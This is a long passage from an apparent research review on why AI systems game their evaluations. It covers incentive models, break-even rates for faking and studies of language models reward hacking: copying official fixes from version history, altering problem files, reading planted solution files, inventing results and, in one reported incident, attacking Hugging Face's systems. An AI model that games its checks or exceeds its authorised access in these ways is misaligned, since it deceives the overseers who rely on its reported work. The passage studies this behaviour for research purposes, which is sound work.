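Ahmadi and colleagues' method starts by accepting every route, then removes any route that somebody games, and repeats this until nobody games. Ann games the exam, so the college drops it. Ben had been taking the exam honestly, but his easiest remaining option is to game the portfolio, so the college drops that too. Both students then do the placement and learn something.

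They prove that no other set of routes produces more real improvement without any gaming. If someone's easiest option in a long list is to game a particular route, that is still their easiest option in any shorter version of the list that keeps the route. No gaming-free list can include that route, so removing it never rules out a good solution.

This guarantee can leave deserving students without a diploma. If the college had no placements to offer, the method would remove both other routes and leave no way to earn a diploma, even though Ben would have learned the exam material. A college might prefer to accept one undeserved diploma so that it can award one deserved one. But once the evaluator allows some fixed number of gamers, finding the best list is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

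Ahmadi and colleagues also consider a model in which the evaluator uses a weighted score and the effects of gaming and improvement are certain. If gaming is the easiest way to gain points, the evaluator can raise the bar by the largest number of points that anyone would find worth gaming for. Every qualified person, and no one else, can then game their way over the new bar. The evaluator makes no mistakes, but nobody improves. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, a higher bar led people to improve because gaming became unreliable for those far below it. When gaming is easy and reliable, a higher bar can sort people correctly without giving them a reason to improve.

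A strict bar looks better if people can improve but can't game the test. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring test. If people who score at least 60 can do the job, and anyone can raise their skill by up to 5 points, a bar anywhere from 60 to 65 makes no errors. Everyone who passes is qualified, and everyone who was already qualified can reach the bar with effort. If people can also game the test, someone with the skill of a 58 might pass a bar of 62 and still be unable to do the job.

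Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, tested stricter classifiers on three real datasets and one synthetic one, with simulated people who could both game and improve. Stricter classifiers made considerably fewer errors, but too much strictness lowered the evaluator's overall benefit, measured as correct acceptances minus wrong ones. A classifier with no errors did not always produce the greatest benefit, since a classifier can avoid errors partly by rejecting people who would have improved to meet an easier target.

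### If agents do not know the rule

Kleinberg and Raghavan doubted that an evaluator could prevent gaming for long by keeping its rule secret, since people can learn about a rule by watching the decisions it produces. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) studies how people behave before they have learned the rule, when they have only uncertain beliefs about how much each measurement counts.

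Their agents look for the least effort that they expect to succeed with some required probability. In a simplified case, agents put more effort into a feature if they expect it to contribute more, and less effort if they are more uncertain about its contribution. Secrecy therefore discourages gaming if agents are especially unsure whether the gameable features count. If they are more unsure about the features the evaluator wants them to work on, secrecy encourages gaming.

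Efthymiou and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of heart disease risk. The evaluator, a doctor, can measure diabetes, blood fats, blood pressure and obesity. Patients can treat these conditions directly, for example with medication, or change their diet, exercise, smoking and drinking. Medication can also lower the risk, so using it isn't gaming, but the doctor would rather patients changed their habits. The simulated patients put substantial effort into habits that the doctor never observed, because each habit affects several of the measured conditions, the same advantage that studying had in the classroom.

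Patients put a smaller share of their effort into habits as they became less certain how much each condition counted. A better diet affects several conditions, so its payoff depended on several uncertain weights, while the payoff from treating a single condition depended on one.

Part of this result comes from the set-up. In each simulation, patients expected only one condition to count, so the others added uncertainty to the value of a good habit but no expected benefit. If patients had expected all four conditions to count about equally, the uncertainties would have partly cancelled, and a habit that helped with all of them might have looked safer than treating any one. Vagueness about the rule is therefore not a reliable defence, because its effect depends on what people believe about the hidden parts.

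### How well a trained model fits

Reinforcement learning fits the central assumption of these models fairly well, because it favours whatever scores well on the evaluator's measurements. If faking can produce all the same measurements as honest work, reweighting them cannot make the honest work score higher.

The idea of limited effort applies less easily to language models. A student who spends an hour cheating loses an hour of study, but a language model may not face this trade-off. For example, the models that used a minus sign to get past a faulty verifier still wrote out a normal-looking solution. When effort isn't limited, a system can do honest work and also game the test, so the condition under which gaming replaces honest work no longer predicts which will appear. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem applies more directly when a length penalty or time limit forces the system to choose.

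These models also assume that agents know how much effort each option takes and how well it works. An AI model in training has to come across a fake first, and most of the *Countdown-Code* models without preliminary fine-tuning never learned the available exploit, which Kleinberg and Raghavan's student would have used immediately. The evaluator may lack this knowledge too. A teacher may know roughly how long it takes to copy homework, but a developer may not know how easily a new model can produce a convincing fake until the model has produced some.

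A model in training also doesn't have to choose deliberately between gaming and improving. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's applicants compare their chances before acting, and each picks the best option given how far they are from passing. Training adjusts one set of habits based on how many attempts passed. It may lead to the same result if the model often tries both approaches and can tell the situations apart. If it can't, a habit of gaming learned on tasks where it nearly passed could spread to tasks where honest work would have scored better.

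People can have more reason to work honestly when they are evaluated repeatedly. Ahmadi and colleagues describe how Harris, Heidari and Wu extended the classroom model so that real improvement lasts into later rounds and gaming does not, which lets the evaluator encourage a wider range of behaviour. Suppose that cheating earns 5 marks an hour, which made studying hopeless in a single term. If what a student learns also counts in a second term, an hour of study replaces 0.8 hours of cheating in each term, or 1.6 hours in all, so studying can be the better choice in the first term. In the final term, cheating would again be the better choice because there is no later term in which the learning could count.

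A trained model does not have this asymmetry, because training can preserve a trick as well as a skill. The returns to both can also change as systems become more capable (discussed in a later section), so weights that favour honest work in one model may not do so in its successor.

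## Whether greater capability by itself tips the balance

As a system becomes more capable, it usually gets better at both honest work and gaming the evaluation. Which one it does depends on which ability improves faster and whether the evaluator's scoring still suits a system that capable.

### If everything improves equally

In the version of the classroom example where an hour of study adds 2 marks to each score and an hour of cheating adds 3 to only one, replacing an hour of study takes 1.33 hours of cheating, so some grading rule can favour studying. If the student becomes twice as quick at everything, study adds 4 marks an hour and cheating adds 6, but replacing an hour of study still takes 1.33 hours of cheating. Giving the student more hours doesn't change this either. Kleinberg and Raghavan's measure of substitutability depends only on how productive the activities are relative to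 one another, so neutral growth, which multiplies the productivity of every activity by the same factor, cannot make honest work impossible to encourage.

Greater capability can tip the balance if it improves studying and cheating at different rates. Suppose each new class studies 20% faster than the last and cheats 30% faster. Cheating starts out 1.5 times as productive as studying, and no grading rule can favour study once cheating is more than twice as productive. The fifth class passes that point, so its students could learn twice as fast as the first class but have no reason to. With the two growth rates swapped, studying would beat cheating even on the test alone by the seventh class.

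Neutral growth can still make a particular grading rule fail. Suppose the test and homework have equal weights, and a student who now has more hours gets near the top of the homework scale, where further effort of any kind adds only a quarter of the usual marks. Another hour of study then adds 1.25 to the weighted grade, while an hour of cheating on the test adds 1.5. The student will start cheating, although cheating has become no easier relative to study. The teacher can prevent this by giving the homework between 67% and 89% of the weight. Similarly, a developer who keeps the same scoring for each new model may start to see gaming that different weights would have prevented.

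Better honest work also raises the success rate at which faking breaks even in Steinhardt's example. If greater capability raises the rating for honest work from 6 to 6.4, the break-even rate goes up from 91% to 98%. A system whose fakes succeed 95% of the time would get a higher average rating by faking when honest work is rated 6, but not when it is rated 6.4.

### A conjectured threshold

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang give reasons to expect greater capability to favour gaming. Their agent divides a limited budget of resources, B, among several aspects of quality, but the evaluator measures only some of those aspects. A larger B represents a more capable agent.

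An agent can game the evaluation by moving effort towards whatever the evaluator measures, which leaves the evaluation as accurate as before. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent also uses resources to produce outputs that the evaluator judges less accurately, without changing the evaluator's code.

They assume that the number of aspects an evaluator can effectively judge never rises as the agent becomes more capable. They reason that capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, so a score of fixed size carries proportionately less information about it. This could happen even if the agent isn't acting strategically. They then add a stronger assumption, that the agent can deliberately devote some amount m to reducing the evaluator's coverage further.

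Wang and Huang's first conjecture is that there is a critical capability level, B\*, below which the agent puts all its resources into producing work and above which it puts some into degrading the evaluation. Their argument compares what one more unit of resources would bring in each use. When B is small, the first units put into production are too valuable to divert. As B grows, further production adds less and less, while they assume the gain from manipulation grows as a power of B, so at some point another unit must bring more in manipulation than in production.

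Wang and Huang's second conjecture is that the evaluator may then be worse off with a more capable agent. If the change at B\* is sharp enough, the harm from weaker evaluation and diverted effort could exceed the benefit of the extra capability. They call this range a capability trap. Until its checks improved, an evaluator in this range would do better with a weaker agent.

Wang and Huang prove neither conjecture. The results they do prove, which a later section covers, take the evaluation as fixed. To complete the argument for the first conjecture, they would have to show that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with B. Otherwise manipulation could become worthwhile at one level of capability and stop being worthwhile at a higher one. The second conjecture depends on the first. They also describe their assumption about coverage as "plausible but not undeniable", and it is easy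 to think of exceptions, such as a system that makes its work easier to judge by supplying a machine-checkable proof with its answer.

Much of the expected bias comes from how the model represents capability. A more capable agent has more resources but gets no better at turning each unit of them into good work. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model applies diminishing returns to the score, so the gains from studying and cheating both diminish, whereas in Wang and Huang's argument the gains from production diminish while the payoff from manipulation keeps growing.

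### A toy version of the threshold

A toy model makes these dependencies easier to see. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and does not come from Wang and Huang or any other source. An agent has B units of effort, spends m of them on faking and the rest on honest work, and maximises

2A × √(B − m) + k × m,

where A is its skill at honest work and k its skill at faking. One more unit of honest work adds A/√(B − m), which shrinks as honest effort grows. One more unit of faking always adds k. The agent starts to fake once k exceeds A/√B, so the threshold is

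B\* = (A/k)².

With A = 1 and k = 0.1, the threshold is 100.

| Total effort (B) | Honest effort | Faking effort | Reward from honest work | Reward from faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 400 | 100 | 300 | 20 | 30 |

Past the threshold, the agent puts every additional unit of effort into faking. Its reward keeps rising, but the evaluator gets no more honest work than before. Honest output has stalled but not fallen, so this is not yet a capability trap. Honest output falls if the agent also becomes better at faking. Doubling k to 0.2 cuts honest effort from 100 to 25 and the reward from honest work from 20 to 10.

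Greater skill at honest work raises the threshold. Doubling A raises it from 100 to 400. If A always grows faster than the square root of B, an agent that starts below the threshold will never reach it.

Improving both skills equally does not prevent a crossover here. If A and k both double, the threshold stays at 100, and an agent with a growing budget will still pass it, because honest work has diminishing returns and faking does not. If the reward from faking were 2k × √m instead, there would be no threshold, and the agent would put about 1% of its effort into faking at any budget.

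Faking approval could soon bring diminishing returns, because ratings have a maximum and an evaluator may learn to recognise a trick it sees often. But a trick that works on every task, such as breaking into the gradebook, may keep yielding returns as long as there are more tasks to use it on.

### Experiments that change capability and little else

To isolate the effect of capability, researchers need to vary it while keeping the training method and the opportunities for gaming the same. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* came close to this in 2022. Its experiments used nine flawed rewards across simulations of traffic, pandemic response and blood glucose control, as well as an Atari game. For each reward, the researchers trained agents of different sizes, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (the adjustable values in a neural network) as the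 smallest.

For five of the nine rewards, larger agents did worse by the true standard, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped on the slip road and never merged, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

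Greater size did no such harm under the other four rewards. In the Atari game, one flawed reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true measure was the game's score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and scored more points. Three of the four harmless rewards contained the right considerations with the wrong weights, while most of the harmful ones measured the wrong thing or monitored only part of the road. Extra capability did damage under five of the nine rewards, but the researchers had chosen all nine for being flawed, so that proportion is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

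Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied how much six language models reasoned before acting, while keeping each model otherwise fixed. All six gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. For the two Claude models, gaming rates with reasoning switched off were at least as high as at any other reasoning level. Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to notice a loophole, but also to decide against using it.

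Models with similar ability to find exploits can also differ widely in how often they use them unprompted. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

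### Training changes inclination as well as ability

The reinforcement learning that makes models better at reasoning also seems to make them more likely to game their evaluations. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings to measure this. In one, a customer-service assistant could withhold the link to a feedback form from angry customers. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a rival assistant. In others, the model could log invalid sales to meet a quota or write code to pass an incorrect test.

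Gaming rose by 32% to 170% in the four pairs of models that compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The rise was smallest in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. Across the pairs, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training had involved coding, so the models may have carried over particular exploits that the training rewarded. They may instead have learned a general style of reasoning that leads to gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they had no access to the leading models' training.

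Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training was reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Typical exploits included copying answers from a file meant for the grader and inventing performance figures for a model the agent had never trained. Because the models' entire later training differed, the comparison can't show which part of it caused the difference, but it rules out the initial training.

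The amount of reinforcement learning a model has had is a poor measure of capability for testing whether capability causes gaming, because the training does more than improve the model's skills. It also rewards any exploits the model finds and may direct its attention to how its work will be judged. OpenAI found that during capabilities training, o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned more about features of their situation, such as whether they were being evaluated.

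Other training can have the opposite effect. Among the models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, Grok 4 gamed most and the two Claude models least. In Thaman's comparison of 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 13.9% for R1-Zero to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Capability alone would make that 0% hard to explain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far newer and generally stronger than several models that did exploit the tasks.

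### Newer models do not always game more

The largest changes in cheating appear between successive models from the same developer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 attempts that had passed automated tests. On SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks based on real bugs, models could sometimes find the official fix in the project's version history and copy it. The audit confirmed cheating only where the record showed that the model had deliberately taken a shortcut relevant to the grade.

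| Developer | Earlier model | Next model compared | Latest model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Each percentage is the share of a model's passed tasks on which it cheated at least once. The first two columns appear to fit the crossover argument. Among the tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, Fable 5 alone cheated on 25, and Opus 4.7 alone cheated on one. Other evaluators also found unusually high rates at this stage. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating on its software tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

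The last column breaks the trend. A small part of the fall comes from how Luo and colleagues counted. They included only passed tasks, so if a model stops cheating on a task it can't do honestly, it fails and the task drops out. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 did pass, it cheated on four, while Fable 5 had cheated on 24. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than Sol, which had cheated on 71, so Astra apparently passed most of those 71 without cheating.

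The reason for the fall is unclear. The newer models may have become good enough to solve the tasks honestly, in which case the growth in capability favoured honest work. Their developers may have trained them not to look for the official fix. The test conditions may also have changed, since Luo and colleagues did not make sure that every model had the same access to the version history and the internet. They decline to attribute the fall to better alignment (closer agreement between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions).

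Developers also learn from earlier failures, which makes trends across model generations harder to interpret. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. OpenAI then built an evaluation informed by the incident, with tasks that were difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards it has in public use, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A drop after a public failure, whatever its cause, does not show how a more capable model would behave if its developer had made no correction. A rise would also be hard to attribute to capability alone if the newer model had spent longer in training environments that rewarded exploits.

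*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models did better on 30 large programming tasks. Models could see tests of individual features, such as searching a database or sorting its contents. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, but none passed all of them.

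Zhao and colleagues call the whole shortfall reward hacking. Some of it clearly is, as when an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But some may be honest error, since a weak programmer can write parts that work separately and fail together. Either way, the result shows honest skill improving with capability on tasks where the models scored almost the same on the visible tests.

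In a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game more often, but clearer evidence that their methods have become more sophisticated. These findings are compatible because a more capable model could carry out a wider range of exploits, but training strongly affects whether it uses them.

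In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard programming tasks, with no internet access and no trace of the official fix, to test whether they would search for it anyway. All except Claude Opus 4.8 did, and its only flagged action looked like normal work for the task. The others searched the project's history first and then the rest of the machine, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui concludes that searching for the answer is a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked it, not a sign of intelligence. That would explain why models search even when there is nothing to find, although Gui did not observe their training.

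Opus 4.8 gamed the test far more often in an audit by the coding company Cursor. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the official fix instead of working it out. In that test, the fix was available through the project's history or the web. The two studies also counted gaming differently. Gui treated routine browsing of the full history as honest even if it revealed later changes, whereas Jain counted any success in which the model retrieved the fix. A model's rate of gaming can therefore vary from almost nothing to most of its successes with no change in its capability.

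## Tasks too hard to do honestly

Some systems fake approval because they cannot do the work. The comparison between faking and honest work has so far mostly covered cases where honest work would get a good rating. When a task is too hard for the system, honest work gets a poor rating, and even a clumsy fake can have a better chance of approval.

One of the small language models in *Countdown-Code* had to combine 6, 83, 96 and 10, using each number once, to make 57. It tried three combinations of addition and subtraction. When none worked, it changed the target in the problem file to 175, the result of its last attempt. The problem had a correct answer, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10, but the model did not find it.

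### How difficulty lowers the break-even rate

Steinhardt's break-even rate of 91%, from *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, assumes that honest work gets 6 out of 7, an uncaught fake 6.5 and a caught fake 1. If a hard task cuts the average rating for honest work to 4, the break-even rate becomes

(4 − 1) / (6.5 − 1) = 3 / 5.5 ≈ 55%.

If the average score for honest work drops to 3, faking breaks even when 36% of fakes succeed. A system whose fakes succeed half the time averages 3.75, which is better than 3 but far worse than the 6 it could earn honestly on an ordinary task.

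The average for honest work depends on how often it succeeds and on how evaluators treat honest failure. Suppose that honest attempts succeed with probability q, and that evaluators give a success 6 and an honest failure 2. The average is then 2 + 4q, and the break-even rate is

p* = (1 + 4q) / 5.5.

The break-even rate falls from 91% when the system always succeeds honestly to 18% when it never does. It stays at 18% only because an honest failure scores one point more than a caught fake. If evaluators gave both a 1, the break-even rate on an impossible task would be zero, as in pass-or-fail scoring. If they gave an honest failure a 4, the rate would never drop below 55%.

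Evaluators can therefore deter faking on hard tasks by rewarding admissions of failure, without getting any better at catching fakes. But success would then be worth only two points more than giving up, instead of four, so a system would have less reason to attempt difficult work.

This assumes that an uncaught fake still scores 6.5. If evaluators gave even apparent successes on a hard task only 4.5, and honest work averaged 4, the break-even rate would be 86%. Difficulty favours faking only when a fake can pass for a success that honest work rarely achieves.

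### Tasks a system can fake but not do

Faking should be most common on tasks that a system can't do honestly but can fake. The table applies the formula above to invented success rates for one system on five tasks of increasing difficulty.

| Task | Honest attempts that succeed | Break-even success rate | Fakes that go uncaught | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 85% | Honest work |
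| 2 | 50% | 55% | 70% | Fake |
| 3 | 25% | 36% | 50% | Fake |
| 4 | 0% | 18% | 30% | Fake |
| 5 | 0% | 18% | 10% | Admit failure |

The system's fakes get worse as the tasks get harder, but at first its honest work gets worse faster. By task 5, its fakes are so poor that admitting failure earns a higher reward.

Suppose a newer system handles each task, whether honestly or by faking, as well as the old one handled the task before it. The newer system does better by faking on tasks 3 to 5, instead of 2 to 4. A developer who tested both systems only on task 2 would see faking stop in the more capable system, while one who tested only on task 5 would see it start.

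If faking improves faster than honest work, the band of tasks where faking pays widens as it moves, because it reaches harder tasks faster than it leaves easier ones. Its lower edge can also disappear. Once more than 91% of fakes go uncaught on task 1, faking pays there too, even though the system can do the task perfectly well. Greater capability can end faking that comes from inability, at least on a fixed task, but it may also produce a system that fakes work it could have done.

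The coding results of Zhao and colleagues are consistent with this. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, though.

### A simulated hand that only seemed to grasp

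A weak system can sometimes fake very well. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the work behind the simulated hand mentioned earlier, which moved in front of an object instead of grasping it. Agents trained with this method started by moving at random, so the hand could stumble on a position that looked right from one angle without understanding its viewers. Training could then reinforce that position.

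In the formula, the honest rating starts low because a hand that moves at random rarely grasps anything. The fake's success rate was high because the flat image made a false grasp hard to recognise. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth and catch the fake but didn't make grasping any easier.

The case shows that the usual claim that weak systems bluff badly depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator has a large enough blind spot, a fake may require almost no skill. The case does not establish that the hand was incapable of grasping, since it may have found the fake first.

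### Experiments that make honest work harder

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, made three puzzles harder while keeping the same ways to cheat. In Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, they cut the guesses allowed from six to two. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, they raised the number of disks from three to seven. In the 15-puzzle, they shuffled the sliding tiles with 50 random moves instead of five. A model could cheat by reading a file containing the solution or by exploiting a bug in the game's code, and software detected both. Five models played each puzzle ten times at each of five difficulty levels.

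Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and puzzles. When a rate is based on only ten games, one game changes it by ten percentage points, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one model's results.

The puzzles also became harder in different ways. Even an excellent player can rarely solve a Wordle in two guesses. Tower of Hanoi has a simple method that always works, but the minimum number of moves rises from 7 with three disks to 127 with seven, so the harder versions mostly add work and chances for mistakes. A model might cheat there to save effort rather than because it could not solve the puzzle.

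Thaman found an effect in the same direction in more realistic work, such as searching server logs and building data-processing programs. The harder versions had two to ten times as much data, along with decoys, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. The available exploits stayed the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls (commands or programs that the model ran) on the harder versions, up from 12.

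Exploit rates rose in all 13 models on the harder versions of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not exploited the standard versions, exploited the harder ones in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs. Those last two increases are too small to be reliable individually, but all 13 models are unlikely to have moved the same way by chance. Thaman describes the result as a complexity threshold, but an experiment with only two levels of difficulty cannot distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise.

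Thaman also joined steps into chains of different lengths. Exploit rates rose moderately up to a length of four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges on data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer test its work and fix what fails, which probably lowers the chance that an honest attempt will pass. The levelling-off suggests that length alone did not cause the jump.

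These experiments compare rates across tasks, but the order of events within a single attempt also fits the explanation. In the coding runs that Gui examined, models typically started honestly and began looking for the official fix only when they got stuck.

Evidence from data analysis is more mixed. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build statistical models to make predictions from tables of data. The agents tried to improve their score on a public test set, and the researchers then checked the result on a hidden one. AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 70.7% for tables of 100 rows, 52.7% for 10,000 rows and 47.9% for 100,000.

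Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger tables make the honest pattern easier to find. This is plausible for two of the three tasks, where the rows came in groups of near-copies, so a 100-row table had only about 20 distinct cases for working out the influence of 50 features.

In the third task, however, the labels were coin flips, so there was nothing to learn. An agent could beat 50% only by fitting the public labels, and a larger table made that harder. Luck alone typically shifts a score by about 11 percentage points with 20 public test rows, but by only about a third of a point with 20,000. The overall decline may therefore have occurred partly because larger tables made faking harder, and not only because they made honest work easier.

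Cheating did not decline as the tables grew in the task where each group of rows had a visible label, such as a user's identity. Each group had its own adjustment to the value agents had to predict, and an agent could find it by looking up other rows from the same group. This worked on the public test but not on the hidden one, where all the groups were new. The general pattern accounted for 40% of the variation in the values, the group adjustments for another 40%, and noise for the rest. Even a perfect honest model would miss the group adjustments, so looking them up would score better on the public test however much data the agent had.

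### When harder tasks bring less faking

A harder task can also be harder to fake. Roth and colleagues tested the difficulty of cheating separately by making the Wordle solution file harder to access across six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the model had to find an encrypted file among many decoys and its key in another folder.

Three models cheated less at each step up in difficulty. The other two, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. The effort of finding the file may not have been the deciding factor for those two, because a prompt that gives the location of a solution file can look like permission to read it.

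In *Countdown-Code*, models cheated less on the harder tasks. After training in an environment that let them cheat, three models attempted two sets of unfamiliar programming problems. On HumanEval, the easier set, between 17% and 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. On a harder set from LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems, the range was 10% to 14%. *Countdown-Code* attributes the difference to cheating being more difficult on the harder problems.

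This result is more striking because the study counted only solutions that passed the visible tests. Fewer honest attempts would normally pass on harder problems, so if the number of successful cheats had stayed the same, they would have made up a larger share of the passes. Their share fell instead, so the number of successful cheats must have fallen faster than the number of honest passes. But the study didn't vary the difficulty of cheating separately, so its explanation remains a suggestion. The models were also carrying over a habit from another task, and they hadn't been trained on the LeetCode problems, where they might have learned which cheats worked.

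*BAITBENCH*'s coin-flip task is another exception. Honest work could not succeed, yet the judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of runs, compared with 82.5% for the task with labelled groups and 72.5% for the task with unlabelled near-copies. This may be partly because the instructions barred agents from using the public test labels except through the scoring program. The other two shortcuts required only training data, which agents were free to use. Prasad and colleagues also told the judges not to count an agent that had looked at the labels if its final submission showed no sign of it. The two judges disagreed most often on this task.

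A model's inclination not to cheat can also outweigh the incentive to do so. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at impossible coding tasks.

### What planted shortcuts show about human approval

Planted shortcuts help measure a model's inclination to cheat, because researchers can make honest work harder without changing the opportunity. The results from Thaman and from Roth and colleagues support the idea that models turn to shortcuts more often as honest work becomes less promising. They provide much less evidence about the upper edge of the band, where a task becomes too hard to fake.

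An AI system can copy an answer from a solution file as easily for a hard puzzle as for an easy one. Writing a false proof that convinces a person may take more skill when the theorem is difficult, but the person may also find the proof harder to check. Deceiving the person gets easier with difficulty only if the added trouble of checking outweighs the added skill required. An experiment with a planted solution file cannot measure either effect.

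A model that copies from a solution file still gives the right answer. Someone who only wanted the Wordle word would have no reason to withhold approval, though someone testing the model's skill would. *BAITBENCH* is closer to faked approval because the submitted work looks good on the public test but fails on new data. Even there, agents had to improve a score, not persuade anyone.

It can also be unclear whether a model knew that a shortcut was off limits. Roth and colleagues counted a model as cheating if it opened the solution file at all, but they acknowledge that some models may have done so out of curiosity. Their standard instructions did not say which files a model could read. Misunderstood rules can explain only part of the cheating, however, because when the instructions explicitly prohibited hacks, cheating fell in all five models but did not stop. Warning agents against shortcuts,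 including duplicated data and overlapping groups, had a smaller effect in Prasad and colleagues' study, where it reduced the cheating rate from 60.2% to 54.0%.

These experiments did not train models on the judgement of someone who might catch them faking. They therefore give no rating for a caught fake, and without one we can't calculate a break-even rate to compare with the results. Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment comes closer, because training against a reward model raised people's approval of answers that were still wrong, but it did not compare easier questions with harder ones.

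## Tasks that are hard to check, and where faking should pay first

The experiments that made honest work harder to do mostly did not make it harder to check. When Roth and colleagues allowed fewer guesses at Wordle, the game could still check instantly whether a guess was right. But a task can also be easy to do and hard to check, so the two kinds of difficulty need to be treated separately.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
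|---|---|---|
| Easy to do | Putting ten names in alphabetical order | Inventing a diet and calling it healthy |
| Hard to do | Solving a large sudoku | Working out why a company is losing customers |

The sudoku and diet examples come from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), an essay on which tasks AI will learn most easily. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

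Honest work gets lower ratings when a task is hard to do. A larger share of fakes goes uncaught when the work is hard to check, even if the system could have done it properly. The example of the company's lost customers involves both kinds of difficulty.

### The parts of checkability

Wei argues that AI is easiest to train on a task when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. For faking, it helps to separate whether a right answer exists from whether experts agree on it. Whether a diet lengthens life has a right answer, but experts may argue about it for decades. It also helps to separate how long a check takes from how much work it takes, since waiting a year to see how a decision turns out may take no work.

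With Steinhardt's ratings (6 for honest work, 6.5 for an uncaught fake, 1 for a caught one), catching one fake in 11 is enough to deter faking. Perfectly checking one output in 11, chosen at random, would achieve that however expensive each check was, so cost alone is a fairly mild obstacle. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* similarly expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

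Noise does more damage because it also hits honest work. If evaluators wrongly give a share f of honest outputs a 1, the average for honest work falls to 6 − 5f, and the share of fakes they must catch rises to

(0.5 + 5f) / 5.5.

That is 9% if evaluators never reject honest work, 18% if they wrongly reject 10% of it, and 36% if they reject 30%. A check that rejects honest work as often as it rejects fakes does not deter faking.

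An error that surfaces after the rating cannot affect it. If training uses this week's ratings, a fake that people discover next year still counts as uncaught.

Disagreement among experts mainly reduces the penalty for failed faking. An evaluator who suspects that a strategy memo is empty but can't point to a mistake may give it a 4 instead of a 1. If honest memos average 5 because some readers dislike their conclusions, and a successful fake scores 6.5, faking breaks even when it succeeds (5 − 4) / (6.5 − 4) = 40% of the time.

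### Is checking easier than producing?

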